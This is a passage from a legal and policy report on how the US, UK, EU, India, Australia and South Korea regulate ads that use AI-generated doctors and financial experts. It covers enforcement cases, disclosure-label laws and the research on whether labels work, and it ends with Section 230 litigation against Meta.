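FINRA has addressed AI more directly. In May 2024, it confirmed in its FAQ about Rule 2210, its advertising rule, that a broker is responsible for its ads and messages whether a person or an AI tool produced them. The answer doesn't mention avatars, but a talking avatar is clearly an AI-generated communication. A broker's ad must be fair and balanced, and may not make exaggerated or promissory claims or predict returns. A presenter who followed the 18% with "and this year will be better" would therefore break the rule even if he were a real manager with a good record.

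Rule 2210 also has a requirement similar to the FTC's that experts be real experts. Anyone who gives a testimonial about a technical aspect of investing must have the knowledge and experience to form a valid opinion. An avatar has neither, even if the ad labels it as synthetic.

The rule's most useful safeguard against synthetic experts may be its long-standing requirement that a registered principal, meaning a qualified supervisor at the firm, approve most ads for ordinary investors before the firm uses them. This means that an identifiable person who could lose their licence has seen the script. In their first year of membership, new firms must also file their widely distributed ads with FINRA.

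That safeguard may soon weaken. In July 2026 FINRA (2026) proposed to replace compulsory approval with "risk-based" supervision, citing changes in social media and generative AI. Firms would write procedures to decide which communications need approval in advance. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* gives ads for complex products and posts by "finfluencers" (financial influencers) as examples. Comments closed on 11 September, and a final change would need the SEC's agreement.

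FINRA argues for the change on the grounds that approval is hard to manage when firms post quickly and AI lets them produce large volumes of material. The argument has some merit, because a principal who approves the four-hundredth version of the same video is not protecting anybody. But a firm could approve the script, the presenter and the presenter's claimed background once, then let software generate the versions. The volume of AI material is also a reason to keep checking what goes into it, and synthetic presenters with professional titles would be an obvious category for firms to keep subject to approval.

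FINRA's known influencer cases involve real people. In March 2024 it fined the broker M1 Finance $850,000 over posts by paid influencers, some of whom called its services "completely free" without mentioning fees, according to Rosen's *When Social Clout Meets Compliance*, a post on a compliance software company's blog. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists similar failures at other firms, including not approving influencers' fixed posts before publication and not keeping copies. M1 had to answer for what others published on its behalf, which suggests that FINRA would also hold a broker responsible if its affiliates used avatars.

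### What a licensed firm has to show and keep

The British and American rules permit a licensed firm to use an AI presenter. The firm's main obligations are the same as they would be with a human presenter.

| Firm | What the ad must contain | What the firm must keep |
|---|---|---|
| UK authorised firm | A balanced account of benefits and risks, and a set risk warning for some high-risk products | An adequate record of each promotion |
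| Adviser covered by the SEC rule | For endorsements, whether the speaker is a client, any payment and any conflict of interest; for returns, results after fees over the required periods | A copy of each ad, evidence that its endorsements comply, and the papers behind any return figure |
| US broker in FINRA | The firm's name, and enough information to make the ad fair and balanced | A copy of each ad, including influencers' posts, and the name of the principal who approved it |

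None of the rules in the table require the firm to disclose that its presenter is synthetic. Where that duty exists, it comes mostly from newer laws on AI-generated people. A prudent firm would keep the script, a record of who approved it, and the employee's consent if the avatar copies a real employee. It would also avoid giving an invented presenter a name and a job title, because viewers would assume both were real.

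The rules are harder to apply when the avatar holds a conversation. The SEC excludes "extemporaneous, live, oral communications" from one part of its definition of an advertisement, and says that a live video call can qualify for the exclusion. It wrote this with human advisers in mind. When a synthetic adviser uses a language model to answer a customer's questions aloud, the conversation is live and spoken. It may also be extemporaneous, since nobody wrote the answers beforehand. But the firm chose the model and its instructions, and thousands of customers may hear nearly the same pitch. The general ban on fraud applies in any case. FINRA's approach is clearer, because it expects its member firms to supervise what their chatbots tell investors and to keep the chat sessions.

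### Stricter rules in the EU, India and Australia

In the EU, a company needs authorisation under MiFID II, the investment services directive, to offer most trading and advice services. A firm from outside the EU can generally serve ordinary investors without authorisation only if they approached it entirely on their own initiative, so it can't rely on this exemption if it recruits them through a Facebook ad. Authorised firms may not make past performance the most prominent feature of an ad. Past performance figures must also cover the previous five years, or the product's whole life if it is newer, so "18% last year" again breaks the rules.

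The EU's market abuse rules come closer to regulating the fake adviser himself. Under a 2016 regulation on investment recommendations, someone counts as an "expert" if he repeatedly proposes investment decisions and either presents himself as having financial expertise or leads others reasonably to believe that he has it. Recommendations must name the individuals who produced them and give their job titles. If an avatar tips a listed share every morning, the people who write the tips therefore have to identify themselves. A scheme with an invented analyst seems unlikely to comply. But the rules cover recommendations about traded investments such as shares, so they probably don't apply to the fund manager in the test case, who praises an app.

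A wider EU reform, the Retail Investment Strategy, is meant to tighten marketing rules. The European Commission proposed it in May 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Firms will have to comply only after the directive is formally adopted and member states have had time to write it into national law. The Commission's proposal would make firms responsible for marketing that influencers publish on their behalf. This would help with licensed brokers whose affiliates invent experts, but would do little about unlicensed sellers.

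India goes further. Since August 2024 its regulator, SEBI, has barred licensed firms from associating with anyone who gives investment advice or makes claims about returns without being registered with SEBI. A licensed broker could not pay even a real, honest influencer to say its app returned 18% if the influencer was unregistered. If the broker used an avatar, it could argue that no outside person was involved, but then the claim would be the broker's own and the advertising code for brokers would apply. SEBI also holds investment advisers solely responsible for the output of any AI tools they use, and requires them to tell clients how much they use AI.

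Australia requires a licence to run a financial services business, and operating without one carries a prison term of up to five years. It also restricts the titles "financial adviser" and "financial planner" to qualified individuals. A business that provided financial services through an avatar it called a "financial adviser" would probably breach both the title restriction and the licensing law. Calling the avatar a "former fund manager", "analyst" or "professor" would avoid the protected titles.

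### The chief executive who did not exist

The clearest enforcement case over an invented financial figure is from California. On 19 April 2023, the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) ordered Maxpread Technologies and Jan Gregory Cerato to stop offering unregistered investments. The department found that Maxpread had tried to mislead people about its chief executive with an AI-generated avatar reciting a script. It also found that the company used investors' money to pay supposed profits to other investors, as in a Ponzi scheme. According to DFPI (2023), Maxpread promised at least 0.6% a day from AI-driven crypto trading, which would multiply an investment almost ninefold if compounded daily for a year.

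The avatar, called Michael Vanes, appeared in a YouTube video promoting the company's "AI-powered arbitrage platform". BehindMLM's *Maxpread Technologies securities fraud C&D from California* (2023), a post on a blog that tracks such schemes, dates the upload to about 12 April, a week before the order. It reports that Maxpread had previously presented a human as its owner and replaced him with Vanes after the blog wrote about the company in January.

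On the same day, the department issued a similar order against Harvest Keeper, which promised a fixed 4.81% a day and had hired an actor to play its fictitious chief executive. Both companies had offered securities without the state's permission and lied to investors, and the department treated them in much the same way even though one used an actor and the other used software. Maxpread's licensing violation would have been enough for an order even if Michael Vanes had been real.

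The order told Maxpread and Cerato to stop selling in California. The announcement mentions no fine or repayment, and DFPI's public record of the case lists no later action. BehindMLM reports that the Alberta Securities Commission had fined Cerato $40,000, plus $125,000 in costs, the previous September over an earlier scheme, and that he then left Canada for Dubai. It also reports that most of the site's traffic in March 2023 came from France, Vietnam and the US, with the US at 9%, so the order could affect only a small part of the company's market.

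### Professors on WhatsApp

On 22 December 2025, in a larger case, the SEC sued three supposed crypto trading platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, and four investment clubs that had allegedly steered customers to them. US investors lost at least $14 million between January 2024 and January 2025, according to the SEC (2025). In its complaint, the SEC alleges that no trading took place, that the investments were issued by companies that didn't exist, and that customers who tried to withdraw money had to pay further fees first.

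The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the clubs allegedly recruited through social media ads, many of which used deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined WhatsApp groups run by a "professor", who commented on the economy and shares, and an "assistant", who dealt with members individually. According to The Hacker News (2025), the pair gave trade recommendations that they falsely attributed to AI-generated "signals". Other members posted screenshots of their winning trades.

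The scheme used copied experts and invented ones for different purposes. A famous face in an ad attracts strangers' attention, but the person copied may see the ad and complain. The professors were invented, so no real person could complain of being copied, and they worked in private chats that a platform's ad reviewers would not see. The SEC has not publicly described the professors as AI-generated. They seem to have existed mainly as text messages, so a person with a phone could have played them, though a language model could now do it for many more groups at once.

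The SEC charged the defendants under the general bans on securities fraud, without needing a rule about professors or avatars. It asked the court for injunctions and civil penalties against all seven, and repayment with interest from the three platforms. Collecting will be harder. The SEC alleges that the money went overseas through a network of bank accounts and crypto wallets, and Cirkor had been administratively dissolved two months before the case began. The Hacker News lists Berge as delinquent.

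The SEC followed the case with a warning to investors, *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*, which is one of the few regulatory statements to describe invented experts directly. It warns that the leader of a group may be a deepfake of a well-known person or "a completely made-up person". It advises people to look up investment professionals on the government's register and contact them through the details listed there. This is good advice, but an entry on a government list does not prove that a firm is genuine. The alert also links to an announcement that US prosecutors had charged a Hong Kong businessman over false adviser forms filed with the SEC for sham companies.

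Section 21 and the American fraud laws apply to whoever wrote the professor's messages or set up the software that did, whoever bought the ads, and whoever received the $14 million. The law firm MDF Law warned in a comment to FINRA that AI financial personas "have no legal existence", but it exaggerated in saying that this leaves regulators with no firm to examine and no human to discipline. Regulators do lose a real face, which used to be the easiest part of the scheme to trace.

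### Punishing people who can be recognised

British prosecutions show how much a recognisable face helps in identifying defendants. In February 2026, seven reality television personalities were fined between £600 and £10,000 at Southwark Crown Court for illegal financial promotions of an unauthorised foreign exchange trading scheme, according to Credit Connect's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* (2026). In April another reality television personality, Aaron Chalmers of *Geordie Shore*, pleaded guilty during a week of action by 17 regulators, and the FCA (2026) had started proceedings against two more people. These defendants were easy to identify because the schemes were paying for their fame.

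Fines of that size are small compared with what a successful scheme can earn, but an influencer who is convicted could also lose future work. That risk may deter real celebrities, and it might push sellers towards invented advisers, who need no fee and can't give evidence against them. There is no public evidence yet that prosecutions have had this effect.

When the FCA can't identify anyone to prosecute, it relies on public warnings and requests to platforms. During the same week, it issued 34 warnings about unauthorised firms or individuals and asked social networks to take down 120 accounts. A warning helps an investor who looks up the trading app's name before paying, but it is less helpful to one who searches for the fund manager, because the seller can quickly reuse the script with a new face and name. Someone who has already paid is usually more likely to recover the money through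 their bank than through a claim against the seller.

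## What do the new laws on AI-generated people require, and do labels work?

Most older advertising rules let a company use an unnamed synthetic presenter without telling viewers that the presenter is AI-generated. New York, California and the EU have passed laws that require a label on such presenters, whatever the product. South Korea requires a label too, and has banned AI-generated experts who mislead buyers of cosmetics, food and medicines. In experiments, people mostly believe a label when they notice it, but the message often persuades them anyway, and labels on some content can make unlabelled fakes look more credible.

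### New York and California label the performer

Section 396-b of New York's General Business Law took effect on 9 June 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a business that produces an ad for its goods or services must "conspicuously disclose" that the ad contains a synthetic performer, if the business has actual knowledge of this. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

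New York's law defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that is meant to pass for a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The invented endocrinologist in the first test ad fits this definition. The copy of Robert Lustig selling "liquid pearls" does not, because viewers can recognise him. New York leaves copied experts to its older privacy and publicity laws. Elizabeth Hartman fits the definition only in the ads that gave her an AI-generated face, since others used a stock image. The law doesn't require a label when a seller hires an actor to play the doctor.

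The law is poorly suited to ads made by affiliates. It applies to someone who deals in a product and also produces the ad for it. In the first test ad, the seller deals in the supplement but didn't make the video, while the affiliate made the video but arguably doesn't deal in the supplement. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the brand probably bears the main responsibility. But the brand is responsible only if it knows that the performer is synthetic. The original bill also counted what the brand's agents and employees knew, but legislators removed those words before passing it. A seller that never asks its affiliates how they make their videos may therefore not have to label them.

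Croke Fairchild notes that careful records of how a company made an ad can supply the knowledge that triggers the duty. The firm still advises clients to keep them, partly because deliberate ignorance looks bad in court. The statute also leaves open whether each ad, each placement or each day counts as a violation. If a whole campaign counts as one violation, the penalty would be negligible for an operation of Kilo's size. The attorney general, the likely enforcer, had issued no guidance by the end of August.

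California's SB 1050 avoids some of these problems. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 16 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on the state's default date, 1 January 2027.

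SB 1050 applies to anyone who creates an ad and causes its publication, which fits affiliates well. It doesn't require actual knowledge. It covers synthetic voices, whereas New York exempts audio ads. A label is required only if the synthetic performer is prominent, for example by demonstrating the product or delivering the sales message, so an AI-generated passer-by doesn't need one. The label's wording must be close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted".

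A breach counts as false advertising. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, expect this to give private litigants a broader and more familiar route than New York's fixed penalties. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing a related bill with the same enforcement provisions, expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases, because private plaintiffs must have lost money as a result of the violation. Prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500. The committee's view seems more realistic, because a buyer would have to show that she lost money because of the missing label rather than the false health claim.

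The interests of the sponsor, a performers' union, help to explain the wording. The union cares whether a human got the job, and the label shows that. But a person with diabetes needs to know whether any doctor recommends the capsule. That person could read either "This performance features a synthetic performer" or "AI-generated" and still think a real doctor stands behind the advice.

### Does an invented doctor resemble an "existing" person?

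Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition covers a copy of a real doctor but, read literally, does not cover an invented one.

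The European Commission (2026) rejected the literal reading in guidelines dated 20 July. It says the definition covers any simulated person who "can plausibly exist", including realistic AI-generated avatars. Only impossible subjects, such as dragons, fall outside it. The Commission argues that the rule exists to reduce deception and fraud, and that a realistic invented person can deceive people too.

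The Commission's argument from the law's purpose is strong, but the wording gives it little support. On its reading, "existing" excludes almost nothing except fantasy, and the requirement that content falsely appear authentic would already exclude most of that. The guidelines don't bind courts, and a seller facing a large fine could argue that legislators chose the word deliberately. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, national authorities will probably follow the Commission, so a careful advertiser should assume that an invented doctor needs a label.

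The Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, but it will rarely apply to ads for real products. The Commission's examples of videos that need a full label include a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product and a teleshopping scene with simulated customers. A cheese commercial with arguing mice, by contrast, is not a deepfake. Advertisers also have to consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see the ad, including older people and those who know little about AI. An ad that would fool them may need a label even if most viewers would see through it.

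The label must be visible or audible when viewers first see the content, so the machine-readable mark that AI services have to embed is not enough. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that someone who regularly earns money from AI content counts as a professional user, so an affiliate can't claim to be a hobbyist. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, content generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label. Sellers can keep running videos of AI-generated doctors made before that date, and an authority may have to work out when a video was made.

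The Act also requires labels on AI-written text that informs the public on matters such as health. This could cover imitation health-news sites like those behind the Kilo ads. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, so a spell-check isn't enough. A seller who meets these conditions may leave the article unlabelled, even if it features an invented expert such as Dr. Hartman.

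A label doesn't make an unlawful ad lawful. Under the guidelines, misleading advertising stays illegal even if it is labelled. In Germany, the ad featuring the endocrinologist could be labelled correctly and still break the EU rule against citing individual doctors in health claims for food.

### The doctor label that California shelved

SB 1146 would have required any ad for a health product that showed an AI-generated or AI-altered health care provider to disclose this or state that no human health care provider was depicted. That is much closer to what a patient needs to know than SB 1050's wording. The bill also covered AI copies of real doctors, which SB 1050 leaves out.

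The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1146. The Senate passed it 36–0, and the Assembly privacy committee recorded no opposition in June. But on 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it "in committee and under submission", according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). The legislature's session ended on 31 August, so supporters will need a new bill. The broader SB 1050, which the advertising industry opposed, became law.

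An earlier draft of SB 1050 exempted ads that broke SB 1146, so that nobody would be liable twice, but the signed version dropped the exemption. A synthetic doctor in a California supplement ad will therefore need the same label as a synthetic model in a jeans ad.

Anyone who revives the bill will have to decide how to treat licensed avatars. One version exempted a digital replica of a health care provider if the ad showed it in that person's profession and the person had consented and agreed with every statement. That seems sensible, because a notice suggesting that nobody qualified was involved would mislead a patient hearing advice that a real endocrinologist had approved. But the June text, as the committee summarised it, had no such exemption.

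California does have a narrower law on AI and medical titles, AB 489, which Newsom signed in October 2025. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) shows that the law extends the state's existing bans on falsely using professional titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functions. It also prohibits wording that implies that the system's advice comes from a licensed human. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction.

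Legislators wrote AB 489 mainly with health chatbots in mind, and a supplement video is neither a chatbot nor an ad for one. A medical board could still argue that the affiliate "deploys" an AI system and that the endocrinologist's advice reaches viewers through it. If a court agreed, the board could pursue the affiliate over a persona like Elizabeth Hartman, who has no licence to revoke. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) records the board's support for the bill and its plan to help create an enforcement code, but not how it would treat advertising avatars.

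### Federal pre-emption and free speech

On 11 December 2025, hours after New York's governor signed the synthetic performer law, the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. According to Croke Fairchild, the order directs the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws and makes some federal funding depend on states not having "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The government would have to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the state law, or Congress would have to pass a statute. Lawyers disagree about whether the order was meant to cover advertising labels, and at the end of August 2026 Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit that directly challenged New York's law. California still passed SB 1050 nine months after the order.

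The First Amendment may be the more serious threat. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that states may require advertisers to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. SB 1050 opens with findings that echo this test, including that its label is "purely factual". The advertising industry argued that the bill "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

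The industry has a point about some ads. A shopper looking at a coat may not care that the model wearing it is AI-generated, and it is hard to say what a label prevents. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* compares such labels with the "dramatization" and "actor portrayal" notices in American commercials, which correct a false impression about a customer's experience rather than simply disclose the use of actors. The libertarian think tank suggested requiring disclosure only when viewers may reasonably rely on the supposed person's experience or professional status.

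That narrower rule would still require a label on a synthetic doctor. It would also be easier to defend against a constitutional challenge than SB 1050, because a false medical credential plainly can deceive buyers. California shelved the narrower rule and passed SB 1050.

### South Korea labels some avatars and bans others

South Korea has gone further than the American states or the EU. The guidelines of the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces the country's advertising law, used to recognise only consumers, celebrities, experts and organisations as endorsers. In April 2026 the KFTC proposed adding virtual persons made with AI or similar technology, as BKL's *AI Virtual Personas in Advertising* (2026) explains. The change took effect on 1 June. An avatar can now clearly be an endorser in South Korea, whereas lawyers might still dispute this under China's definition or the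 US rule on testimonials.

The labelling requirements are unusually specific. The Korean law firm Lee & Ko, writing for Chambers (2026), reports that the words "Virtual Person" must appear close to the figure for as long as it is on screen. This rules out the familiar trick of flashing a disclosure for a second at the end of a video. A blog post must give the warning in its title or at the start of the text.

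Even with a clear label, an ad may be unlawful if its persona reports an experience that nobody had. For example, a virtual customer might say "I tried it myself" or appear in before-and-after pictures that don't reflect real results. The same probably applies to the endocrinologist's line "I recommend this to my patients", because it implies a history of treating patients that doesn't exist. The FTC's testimonials rule might not cover that line, however.

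Parliament then amended the Cosmetics Act to cover AI-generated experts. The amendment was promulgated on 26 May and takes effect on 27 November 2026. According to ChemRadar's *South Korea Amends the Cosmetics Act to Prohibit Misleading Advertisements* (2026), a compliance firm's summary, it bans ads that use AI-generated sound, images or video that people can't easily tell from the real thing, if the ad could mislead them into believing that doctors, pharmacists, professors or other experts guarantee, certify, recommend or use the product. South Korea already restricted claims that real doctors recommend a cosmetic or food. Under the amendment, sellers can no longer defend such an ad by arguing that no real doctor was involved.

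The National Assembly passed matching amendments for food and medicines in the same package, to take effect after a grace period, according to Economist Korea's *AI Doctor Ads Banned”...MFDS, Tightens Labeling and Advertising Regulations*. The article describes the change as a ban on using AI-generated images to advertise food and medicine. The text of the cosmetics amendment is narrower, and a cosmetics company can still use an AI-generated model who doesn't pose as an expert.

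It is unclear whether the ban covers a synthetic doctor that carries a label. The ban applies only if consumers could be misled, so a seller might argue that a constant "Virtual Person" caption prevents that. If the argument succeeded, the ban would add little to the labelling rule. The better answer is that the caption tells consumers the doctor is not human but does not correct the belief that doctors recommend the cream, which is the belief the law is about.

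| Law | Covers an invented doctor? | Covers a copied doctor? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 396-b | Yes, except in audio ads | No | A conspicuous label, if the business knows |
| California, SB 1050 | Yes, if prominent | No | A label in roughly prescribed words |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes | A clear label at first exposure |
| South Korea, KFTC guidelines | Yes | Not clear | A label for as long as the figure appears, and no invented experiences |
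| South Korea, Cosmetics Act | Yes | Yes, if AI-generated | No ad that could make people think experts back the product |

Every general law in the table requires a label for the "former fund manager" in the second test case, because none is limited to particular products, but none bans him outright. South Korea's new bans cover only cosmetics, food and medicines, so a Korean ad for the trading app would be allowed with the "Virtual Person" caption, though the ban on invented experience might apply to his fictional career. Otherwise the authorities would have to rely on licensing law.

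### What Korean enforcement shows so far

The fake doctor linked to 8.1 billion won of sales predates the new bans, so the ministry used older rules on false advertising when it referred his distributor to prosecutors, as it did with other sellers who used AI personas. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Doctor Used in Fraudulent Anti-Aging Product Ads in South Korea*, an AI-written summary, counts all of those sales as harm caused by the AI, which the sales figures can't show.

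Officials could therefore already act against synthetic doctors when the product claims were false. The new bans should help most when the claims are vague or hard to disprove. A prosecutor would only have to show that viewers could take the AI-generated man for a doctor recommending the product, and would not need witnesses on whether yeast can lower someone's "body age". The bans would have done less to shorten the delay in this case, where sales continued for about six months after the ministry first asked platforms to remove the videos.

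The KFTC is trying to speed up its own cases. In June it proposed cutting the maximum extension for businesses to submit evidence from 30 days to 15, and suspending ads that sellers keep running without providing evidence. It also set up a team in March to monitor advertising.

A separate South Korean law on false information, which took effect in July 2026, lets courts award up to five times the proven loss. JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* reports that it covers news organisations and social media influencers. The distributor must have known the information was false and meant to cause harm or gain an unfair benefit. A seller who invented a doctor to sell capsules would struggle to deny knowledge or intent, but an anonymous supplement account may not count as an influencer. Critics worry more about the law's effect on political speech, because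 private platforms have to decide what is false.

### Are warned viewers still persuaded?

The best evidence on purchases comes from a sales experiment in finance, *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019), in which a company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from either a person or a voice chatbot. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

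An effect that large suggests that some sellers have a strong reason to leave the label off. But a spoken announcement at the start of a phone call is much harder to miss than a caption in a video feed. The effect was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later, and among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the same announcement would probably have a smaller effect today.

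In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much their views changed or how accurate they thought the message was.

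Readers of the policy messages could judge the reasons given without trusting the author. Viewers of the blood-sugar ad can't judge whether the capsule works, so they rely more on the doctor, and a label that discredited her might have more effect. The study's label also didn't discredit anyone, since it described the AI as an expert.

People may find video harder to discount than text. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who had been warned that the video was fake still used it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The experiments were fairly small, with a few hundred people in each, and they tested confessions rather than advertisements.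 Even so, someone who has watched a deepfake of a well-known surgeon recommending a supplement may continue to associate him with it after learning that he never recommended it.

In medicine, labels do seem to lower trust. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical answers to health questions and changed only who they were told had written them. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had been involved, even if a human doctor was involved too, and they were less willing to follow it. The study measured ratings and intentions, so it can't show what patients would do. But it is the closest of these experiments to the endocrinologist's ad, and it suggests that a label people notice would reduce her sales somewhat.

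None of these experiments showed people an ad with a synthetic doctor, and their results don't give a single estimate of how well labels work. A prominent notice would probably reduce sales, but some viewers would still buy the capsule after reading and believing it.

The wording of a label also matters. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which content various terms described. People applied "AI generated" to content made with AI whether or not it was misleading, and applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content whether or not AI had made it. Most of the new laws prescribe or allow wording like "AI generated", which describes how an ad was made and not whether it is misleading. "No doctor recommends this product" would be more useful to a buyer than "synthetic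 performer", and few advertisers would run an ad with that caption, which is some evidence that it would work. It would also fit an ad that uses an actor in a white coat.

### What labels do to other ads

Dishonest sellers won't label their AI-generated doctors, so labels may matter more for their effect on unlabelled ads than on labelled ones. In the first experiment of *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020), with 5,271 people, warnings on some false news headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines. They also made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. Readers apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. If the same happens with ads, honest companies that label their avatars make unlabelled AI doctors a little more believable. Advertising may differ, since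 people don't expect ads to have been fact-checked, but a legal duty to label AI could create that expectation.

Labels can also reduce trust in honest uses of AI. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines with and without an "AI-generated" label on nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. The label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, even when a human had written them, because people assumed that AI had written them entirely. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. A pharmacist who licenses an avatar to read out advice she wrote herself could expect a similar loss of trust.

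General warnings about deepfakes may be worse than labels on particular videos. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings made people distrust real political videos without helping them spot manipulated ones. Public campaigns about AI doctors could similarly lead patients to doubt genuine videos from their own hospital.

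These side effects are an argument for keeping compulsory labels narrow and for banning synthetic experts from some ads altogether, as South Korea has done. A ban on invented doctors in supplement ads would do little harm to honest companies, because an ad in which an invented doctor recommends a capsule to her patients is always dishonest. The main exception is a licensed avatar of a real doctor, which an exemption like the one in the earlier version of SB 1146 could protect.

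Pennycook and his colleagues also tested a remedy, marking some true headlines as verified. The extra belief in unmarked false headlines then disappeared, because readers no longer assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. The equivalent in health advertising would be a mark showing that someone has confirmed a doctor's registration and consent. Meta's blue badge would not be enough, since Meta gave it to some of the AI doctors that Maldita.es found on Instagram.

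## What must the platforms that carry the ads do?

In most countries a platform has to act on an unlawful ad only once it knows about it, and in the US it often doesn't have to act even then. The EU requires platforms to remove illegal ads after someone reports them. Taiwan and Singapore make platforms check who the advertiser is before an ad runs. Some of the strictest rules cover only financial ads, so platforms will have stricter duties for the ad with the "former fund manager" in the second test case than for the one with the invented endocrinologist in the first.

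### Section 230 and who wrote the ad

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Suppose a diabetic in California sues Meta for running the endocrinologist's ad. The claim would normally fail at the start, even though the affiliate paid Meta to show the ad. Meta runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher because choosing which ads to show is a publisher's job, and the affiliate made the video.

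The law makes exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, and the intellectual property exception may help experts whose likenesses are copied. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the newscaster Karen Hepp sue Facebook over a dating ad that used her photograph, because it counted her right to control the commercial use of her image as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, counts only federal intellectual property, and no general federal law gives people this right. Meta's terms send most disputes with users to California.

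Most other plaintiffs have argued that Meta helped to write the ads. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's content, so a platform that contributes materially to what makes an ad illegal loses the protection.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, has got furthest with this argument. Fake Facebook ads showed him promoting cryptocurrency schemes. According to Midpage's case summary, *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), he alleges that Meta had known about the ads since 2019 and that its ad tools, some of which use AI, helped to create them. Stempel reported for Reuters, in *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*, that Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case in 2024 and let Forrest try to prove negligence.

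In August 2026 Judge Pitts sanctioned Meta for failing to keep records of how the finished ads looked. He will tell the jury to assume that Meta's tools helped create every ad whose record is missing, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). This is a large advantage for Forrest, because Meta's Section 230 defence largely depends on whether its tools helped create the ads. Meta can still ask the court to dismiss the case on immunity grounds, according to La Nación's *Juez federal sanciona a Meta por destrucción de pruebas*.

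The same week, in other suits against Meta and TikTok, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a platform immunity from being sued. MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reports that the court therefore dismissed the companies' early appeals. A platform that loses this argument before trial must usually wait until the case ends to appeal, which makes settling more attractive.

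### The Bouck ruling and its short life

*Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fake investment groups, went further than Forrest's on generative AI. The plaintiffs had bought shares in a Chinese company from scammers who pushed up the price and then sold. Some ads impersonated Savita Subramanian, head of US equity strategy at Bank of America, and promised daily returns of 30–40%.

Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) explains that the decision rested on three Meta tools, most importantly Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to vary an ad's text and images. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about 10% weekly returns, it added a line about people "living paycheck to paycheck". Seeborg reasoned that the scammers had supplied the idea but Meta had created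 the new wording.

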